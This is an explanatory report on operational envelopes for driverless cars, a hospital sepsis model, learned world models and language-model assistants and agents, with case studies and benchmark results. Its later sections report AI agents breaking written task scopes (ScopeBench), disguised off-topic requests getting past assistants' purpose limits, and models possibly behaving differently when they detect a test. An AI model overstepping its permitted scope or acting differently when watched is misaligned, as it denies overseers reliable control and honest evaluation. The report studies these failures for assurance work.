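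Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. In the United States, a company has to file a recall for a safety defect even if the remedy only changes software or operating rules. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed its "approved scope of operation" on the day of the accident. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

A month later, these controls failed during a sudden storm in Atlanta. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that water trapped an empty Waymo before the National Weather Service issued any warning and before the company's internal triggers took effect.

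A journalist's trip on the same day also shows a fallback failing. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes how her taxi tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded car park. About 15 minutes after a remote worker reversed it out, the car drove into a flooded road at normal speed. It then got stuck a third time, under a bridge. Her usual 20-minute journey took two and a half hours.

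The weather controls estimate the risk of flooding in an area and don't measure the water in front of the car. If the road floods at time t₁, the controls react at t₂ and a car then needs a further time s to reach safety, the car is exposed for

t₂ − t₁ + s.

An early forecast can make t₂ earlier than t₁, but in Atlanta t₂ came later. A water detector on the car could close the gap if the car stops when it detects deep water. It would also work for floods not caused by weather. Waymo didn't answer the newspaper's question about how its cars would respond to a burst water main.

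The company's other option is to stop service before a storm arrives. It suspended service in six southern cities in May (AccuWeather, *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*, 2026). In November it announced a pause in the San Francisco Bay Area from the 23rd because of forecast storms (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Pausing service amounts to one envelope check for the whole fleet. It avoids the delay, but the admission rate is zero until the pause ends, even on roads that stay dry.

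### Driverless taxis on freeways

Waymo's largest recent violations followed a widening of its domain. The company began carrying passengers on California freeways (motorways) in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Its cars then repeatedly entered lanes that were closed for construction:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars passed ramp closure signs and entered planned work zones | Limits on freeway driving until Waymo had improved its handling of closures |
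| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | New limits, then a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updated the software | Freeway driving resumed from 25 June |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven more incidents in closed lanes | California ban, nationwide halt and recall of 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the spring incidents and the June update, and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) gives the autumn count. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard" because people and equipment were in the work zones.

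A closed lane is outside any sensible envelope for a taxi, but the cars drove into closed lanes for different reasons. The Phoenix closures were planned, so a check against a schedule of closures could have kept the cars off those ramps. In the Bay Area, Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. An envelope check that relied on the same recognition software would have failed in the first case. In the second, a check could have helped only if it could overrule the driving software.

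The June update addressed both problems and made cars slow down when they might be in a work zone. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. Yet *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that on 5 November three taxis drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

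The incidents don't show whether the update made the cars safer per mile around closed lanes. Waymo expanded its California service area in August, and nobody has published how many closures its cars passed before and after the update. Even a lower error rate can lead to just as many incidents if the cars drive more. The ban doesn't depend on this comparison, since the update had clearly not removed the hazard.

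Several of the incidents happened in groups, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 5 November. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, so a fleet's behavior varies less than that of a group of human drivers. But when the first car enters a closed lane, the operator could block that stretch for the rest of the fleet.

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. This could be true even though the cars handle closed freeway lanes badly, because such closures are a small part of driving. This is another example of a pooled score hiding a weakness in rare conditions.

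Waymo has narrowed the domain again for now by stopping driverless freeway trips throughout the United States. California will lift its ban when the company shows that its corrections work, including for construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In the meantime, Waymo plans to continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Widening an envelope requires this order, with new evidence collected before driverless operation begins.

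### A software update inside the same envelope

A new software version can break behaviour in conditions that were already permitted. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* concerns cars that passed stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. The recall covers software released from 20 August 2025 until a corrected version came out on 5 November. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's stop sign was still extended.

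School buses are a normal part of city traffic, so every one of these trips would have passed a check of location, weather and road type. To catch this kind of fault, a developer has to repeat the old fidelity tests on each new version before releasing it.

The update may not have worked either. In November 2026, NHTSA began asking whether it had failed, because most of the reported violations happened after Waymo said the update was installed.

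### A sepsis model at a new hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, an American company whose software holds many hospitals' patient records, sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals later used it, although little information about its accuracy was public.

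In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Their main measure was the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives a value of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the result at Michigan was 0.63.

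With an alert threshold in the range that Epic recommended, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays. Only 843 of these patients had sepsis, so 88% of the alerts were false. The model also missed the other 1,709 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It identified 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors hadn't given antibiotics in time, but staff would have had to work through many false alerts to find them.

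This case may involve more than leaving an envelope. Michigan's patients could differ from those at the original three health systems, and medical practice could have changed since 2015. But Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently, so the reference for fidelity would change even if the patients were the same. The comparison can't separate these effects.

An envelope check on each patient would probably have found nothing wrong, because the age, pulse and temperature of a typical adult inpatient in Michigan are within the usual ranges. The hospital needed to test the model on its own patients before relying on it. Even a small test of about 1,500 stays would have included 100 patients with sepsis, enough to estimate a detection rate of 33% to within about 9 percentage points.

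In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic was overhauling the model. The company changed its definition of sepsis and began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

### Which failures could a check have prevented?

An investigator can first ask whether the context was inside the written envelope. If it was, either the model needs repair or the envelope is too wide. If the context was outside, the next step is to find out whether a check detected this, and then whether the system responded safely. The cases above differ at each of these points:

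| Case | Inside the written envelope? | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla in Williston | No, wrong type of road | A map check |
| The two Ford crashes | Yes for road and lane, no for the driver's attention | A lower maximum speed and a better check on the driver |
| Waymo flood in San Antonio | Yes, until Waymo narrowed the envelope that day | A rule to stop when the car detects deep water |
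| Waymo floods in Atlanta | No, but the check reacted too late | Reliable water detection on the car |
| Phoenix freeway closures | No, closed roads | A check against planned closures |
| Bay Area freeway closures | No, closed lanes | Separate detection of cones, with power to stop the car |
| Waymo and school buses | Yes | Tests of each new software version |
| Sepsis model in Michigan | No published limits | A test on local patients |

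A simple envelope check would probably have been enough in only two of the eight cases, Williston and Phoenix. In both, the deciding condition was a fact about the road that someone could have stored in a map beforehand. The eight cases can't show how often checks succeed, because a correctly refused trip rarely leads to an investigation or a news report. The logs described in the previous section could show this if they also recorded conditions on the refused route.

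## Can language models and learned simulators be given an envelope?

Developers can give a language model an envelope if its task is narrow enough, and they can restrict a learned simulator to conditions that resemble its training data. In tests, however, many language models answered questions or took actions outside their stated limits. No general method exists yet for finding the boundary of a learned simulator's envelope.

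### Why general-purpose models are harder

The helicopter weight estimator takes 14 flight parameters, and engineers could set limits for each. But a language model accepts almost any text, and its answer may depend on the topic, the wording or something the user wrote ten messages earlier, none of which is a number with a minimum and a maximum. The same model may also summarise a contract for one user and explain a drug dose to the next, so engineers can't derive limits from a single use.

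*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) was an early proposal to write operational design domains (ODDs) for such models. Khlaaf argued that the models have so many applications that evaluating their risk is "intractable" without an operational envelope. She proposed assessing one application at a time, as aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general. Her taxonomy covers the application, the people involved, the part of the system where harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age, and assets such as data. It helps assessors look for hazards, but most of its entries are labels such as "law" or "end user", so a program would still need a rule for which inputs each label covers.

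Some tasks have rules for deciding which inputs fall inside the envelope. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) separates formal tasks, such as algebra, from open-ended ones, such as medical diagnosis. A verifier can prove that an answer is complete only for formal tasks, and only within a stated operational design domain (ODD). For example, a program can decide whether an input is a quadratic equation, but not whether a patient's question is routine.

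Another difficulty is that the region where a general-purpose model works is a by-product of its training data, so someone has to discover it after training. The designers of a motorway driving system, by contrast, choose its limits first and then build it to work within them.

### The admissibility ladder

A *world model* is a learned simulator that predicts what will happen after an action, often by generating video. Developers use world models to test a *policy*, the software that chooses a car's or robot's actions. In ordinary simulation, engineers test the policy in a simulator they have already validated. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a world model is itself unvalidated.

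Most driving world models learn from recordings of human drivers. People rarely steer towards a kerb at speed, so the recordings contain few examples of what happens next. A faulty policy might do this, so the simulator has little data about some of the actions a safety test most needs to cover.

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels for world models. A model must meet the requirements of each level before it can move to the next.

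| Level | What the developer has to show | What a test verdict is worth |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic and stable | Nothing yet |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different videos | Nothing yet |
| L2 | A declared envelope and time limit, with detection and refusal of inputs outside | Valid inside the envelope |
| L3 | A way to tell the simulator's failures from the policy's | Valid inside, and failures outside are traceable |
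| L4 | Results in simulation predict results in reality | Counts as safety evidence inside the envelope |

The envelope at L2 is the range of conditions in the training data, so its boundary is "statistical rather than specified". The time limit is necessary because errors build up as a simulation runs. To detect inputs outside the envelope, Oefinger and colleagues suggest using conformal thresholds, or training several models and checking whether they disagree.

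From L2 upwards, the ladder follows the two-step procedure. The simulator performs the envelope check by rejecting unfamiliar inputs. L2 also calls for checking the simulator's reactions against real behaviour, but only L4 requires measured agreement between its verdicts and real outcomes.

Visual quality is also a kind of fidelity, but developers measure it at L0, before anyone has declared an envelope. The ladder therefore requires an envelope before measuring the fidelity of the verdicts, but not that of the images. Visual scores are pooled across scenes, so a score can improve just because the test set contains more of the scenes that the model renders well.

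The evidence for L4 is a correlation, which is weaker than agreement. Suppose three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of simulated trips but in only 60%, 40% and 20% of real ones. The correlation is perfect and the simulator ranks the policies correctly, but it badly overstates how safe they are.

Oefinger and colleagues say there are not yet general L2 protocols, which would define a training envelope and reliably detect inputs outside it for any kind of robot. They also haven't established that the five levels are sufficient or in the right order.

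### A test on two driving simulators

Oefinger and colleagues tried the lower levels on two world models for driving, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They used 400 clips, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres, such as curving left or stopping. Each model received a commanded path and generated a video. Another trained model then inferred the car's manoeuvre and path from the video.

| Measure | Level | Vista | Epona |
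|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video (lower is better) | L0 | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| The same, with more weight on motion | L0 | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Difference from real driving paths (lower is better) | L0 | 2.72 | 2.59 |
| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | L1 | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | L1 | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Videos ending within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | L1 | 8% | 28% |
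| Time limit for following the path | L2 | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's videos look more like real ones, but Epona follows commands better on every measure. This case is enough to show that realistic videos don't guarantee that a simulator responds correctly to actions, though we can't tell from one pair of models how often this happens. The models also differ in design, size and training data, and Oefinger and colleagues generated Epona's videos themselves but scored Vista videos that others had already released.

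The requirement for L1 is low. A model passes if it carries out the right manoeuvre significantly more often than chance, which is one time in eight. With 400 videos, a success rate of 16% would be enough. Vista passed even though two-thirds of its videos showed the wrong manoeuvre.

The time limit is the longest period over which the average distance from the commanded path stays within 1.8 metres, half the width of an American traffic lane. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 22 metres in Vista's limit of 1.6 seconds and 44 metres in Epona's 3.2. Even these limits are generous, because a car 1.8 metres from the lane's centre is straddling the line, and some videos stray further than the average.

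Neither simulator has reached L2. The researchers compared the videos with the commands rather than with the physics of a real car, and neither simulator rejects unfamiliar inputs.

Generated videos sometimes don't give a usable result. *CaliBench* (2026) tests whether video models reproduce known probabilities, such as those of a roulette wheel, and several models often left the ball in an ambiguous position. The paper reports the share of videos with a clear outcome separately from how well those outcomes match the true probabilities. These two figures resemble the admission rate and in-envelope fidelity, although nobody can tell whether a video has a clear outcome until the model has generated it.

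### Deciding which predictions to trust

A robot can also use a world model to plan, by simulating several actions and choosing the one with the best predicted result. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, propose a certificate for such plans. For each alternative action, they compute

certificate = predicted advantage − model error × coverage gap.

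The predicted advantage is how much better the planner's choice looks than the alternative. The coverage gap is large when the training data contain few examples of either action. If the planner always picks an action that makes up a share p of the recorded actions, and the alternative makes up a share q, the gap is √(1/p + 1/q).

Suppose the predicted advantage is 0.2, the model error is 0.05 and p is 50%. If q is 25%, the gap is about 2.4 and the certificate is about 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08. If q is 1%, the gap is about 10 and the certificate is about −0.3. With a tolerance of 0.1, the planner's choice passes in the first case and fails in the second, because the data can't rule out that the alternative is much better.

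Kim and colleagues measured *regret*, the amount by which the chosen action falls short of the best one available. In a simulated task of pushing objects around a table, average regret was 0.06 for certified decisions and 0.38 for the others. Video quality did not indicate which decisions were good. When the certificate fails for lack of data, the developers record new examples of the missing actions, which extends the envelope where the planner needs it.

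*DreamLedger* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead draws the boundary while the robot is working. The robot records every prediction it relies on and whether it came true, sorted by operating condition, region and how far ahead it reached. When the estimated chance that a prediction is right falls below a threshold, the robot takes another look or relies on one that reaches less far ahead.

In one simulation, a drone with a weak world model flew through indoor corridors. Over 20 flights, it relied on about 50 failed predictions without this gate and 19 with it, and reached its goal 68% of the time either way. The gate can also make a robot too cautious. In a navigation test with one especially difficult region, using the recorded history cut failed predictions by 53% but lowered the share of goals reached from 39% to 29%.

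The record covers only predictions that the robot acted on. With the weak drone model, the predictions the robot didn't act on were wrong about 10 percentage points more often. A planner also seeks out situations where the model predicts good results, and some of those predictions will be too optimistic. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends rechecking a model's confidence whenever the policy changes.

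### Language models with a stated purpose

A company that builds an assistant on a language model usually describes its purpose in a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions. The model then has to act as its own envelope check by refusing requests outside that purpose. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested this behavior with 21 assistants, including one for bank customers and one for scheduling medical appointments. The off-topic requests were harmless exam questions. In a harder version of the test, another language model rewrote the questions to look on topic.

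These are some of the results in English:

| Model | On-topic requests accepted | Off-topic requests refused | Disguised requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99% | 99% | 29% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 100% | 70% | 4% |

The two best models made few mistakes of either kind. But the test measures only the check, not whether the on-topic answers were right. Lei and colleagues also note that there are too many possible off-topic requests to test them all, so these rates apply only to exam questions and this kind of disguise.

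The context also includes the earlier conversation. After Llama-3.3, acting as a human resources assistant, answered one disguised off-topic question, its refusal rate for openly off-topic questions fell from nearly 100% to 53%. A check of only the latest message would miss this effect.

Adding a reminder of the system prompt after each request raised Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85%, while it still accepted 98% of on-topic requests. The same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reject 43% of on-topic requests, up from 3%. Developers therefore have to measure, for each model, how often it accepts disguised questions and how often it rejects on-topic requests.

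### A provable limit on answers

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, describe a check with a mathematical guarantee. It uses a small *guide model* trained only on text from the permitted domain. The main model proposes an answer y to a prompt x, and the system accepts it only if

L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y),

where L and G are the probabilities that the main model and the guide give the answer, N is its length in tokens (short pieces of text), and k sets how strict the check is. After T rejected answers, the system declines to respond. The probability that the system gives any particular answer y is therefore at most

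T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

The guide does not receive the prompt, so an attacker cannot raise this limit by changing it. If the guide gives each token of a 20-token answer a probability of 1/64, then with k = 3 and T = 1 the limit is 2⁶⁰ × 2⁻¹²⁰ = 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. If the answer is on topic and the guide gives each token a probability of 1/4, the formula gives 2²⁰, which is above 1 and so restricts nothing.

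A stricter limit also rejects more good answers. On a set of medical research questions, the unrestricted model scored 73.4%. The score fell to 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ for each off-topic answer in the test set, and to 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰.

The guarantee covers each answer separately, so a billion forbidden answers, each with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, would together have a 10% chance of appearing. Nobody can list every forbidden answer, so Emde and colleagues certify the system against a sample of them. The guide also doesn't take the question into account, so the check might accept "once a year", a good answer from a tax assistant about filing a return, as advice on how often to shower.

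### Agents with a written scope

An agent can leave its envelope through its actions as well as its answers. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 30 security-testing tasks with a written scope, such as an instruction not to change who owns a customer support ticket. No task could be completed without breaking its scope. The models stayed within scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs.

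More capable models weren't consistently better or worse at keeping to the scope. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 81% of the tasks without a scope and kept to the scope in 70% of runs when given one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 71% and kept to the scope in 34%. Writing the scope as a formal document instead of a casual message made no consistent difference. Violation rates would probably be lower in ordinary work, where an agent can often reach its goal without breaking the rules.

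A model may also fail to apply a limit it can calculate. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), models that could do the calculations still accepted beam loads 10% to 30% above the point of collapse. Giving them a Python tool made no detectable difference, but giving them the certified limit and its comparison with the load brought rejections close to the maximum. When a limit is this precise, ordinary software can make the comparison and reject the request.

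*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes such a separate check for agents. Its ODD includes rules as well as physical limits. For example, a robot may be physically able to get through a crowded hospital corridor when hospital policy forbids it. If a plan goes outside the ODD, the check cuts it back to the permitted part. The paper leaves open how to guarantee the check's verdict when conditions drift from those under which the ODD was certified.

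Some models may also behave differently when their input looks like a test. Caldwell and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks resemble a hacking competition, which could make a model more or less cautious than it would be with a real client. If so, the envelope has to include "being tested" as a condition. This condition is hard to account for because it holds in every test and never in real use, much like the dormant input in the separation theorem. Developers can make tests harder to distinguish from real use, or measure the model's behaviour in real use under close supervision.

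### A pre-check for a market forecast

Mohanty (2026), in *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting*, reports an experiment that a simple check would have stopped. A language model read each day's headlines and scored their importance for the American stock market from 0 to 100. Mohanty wanted to know whether the score improved forecasts of the next day's risk for two stock funds. One of the forecasts was

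h = q · exp(c + d z),

where q is the risk implied by option prices, z is the rescaled news score, and c and d are numbers fitted to data from 2022. Mohanty had required d to be zero or positive, on the assumption that important news doesn't reduce risk. For both funds and both types of forecast, the fitted weight on the news score was exactly zero.

With d = 0, the forecast is the same whatever the score. But Mohanty had paid for 856 scores for later dates before fitting the weights. The measured improvement was exactly zero, but the experiment hadn't tested whether the scores help, so the right verdict was "not applicable" rather than "inadequate".

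Mohanty now recommends five steps:

1. Fix the forecasting model, the test values and the smallest change in the forecast that would matter, δ.
2. Fit the weights on the calibration data.
3. Vary the news score while keeping the other inputs fixed, and record the largest change in the forecast, D.
4. Stop if D is below δ.
5. Otherwise, buy the later scores and measure the forecast's accuracy.

This would have saved the $16.17 that the later scores cost, a small sum here but a larger one in a bigger study.

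Like L1 of the admissibility ladder, the pre-check tests whether the output responds to an input at all. It doesn't test whether a day's conditions are inside an envelope, and passing it doesn't mean that the forecast is accurate. When Mohanty allowed negative weights, all four forecasts responded to the news score, but none clearly improved. A simple count of the headlines, which took almost no resources, clearly improved one of the four.
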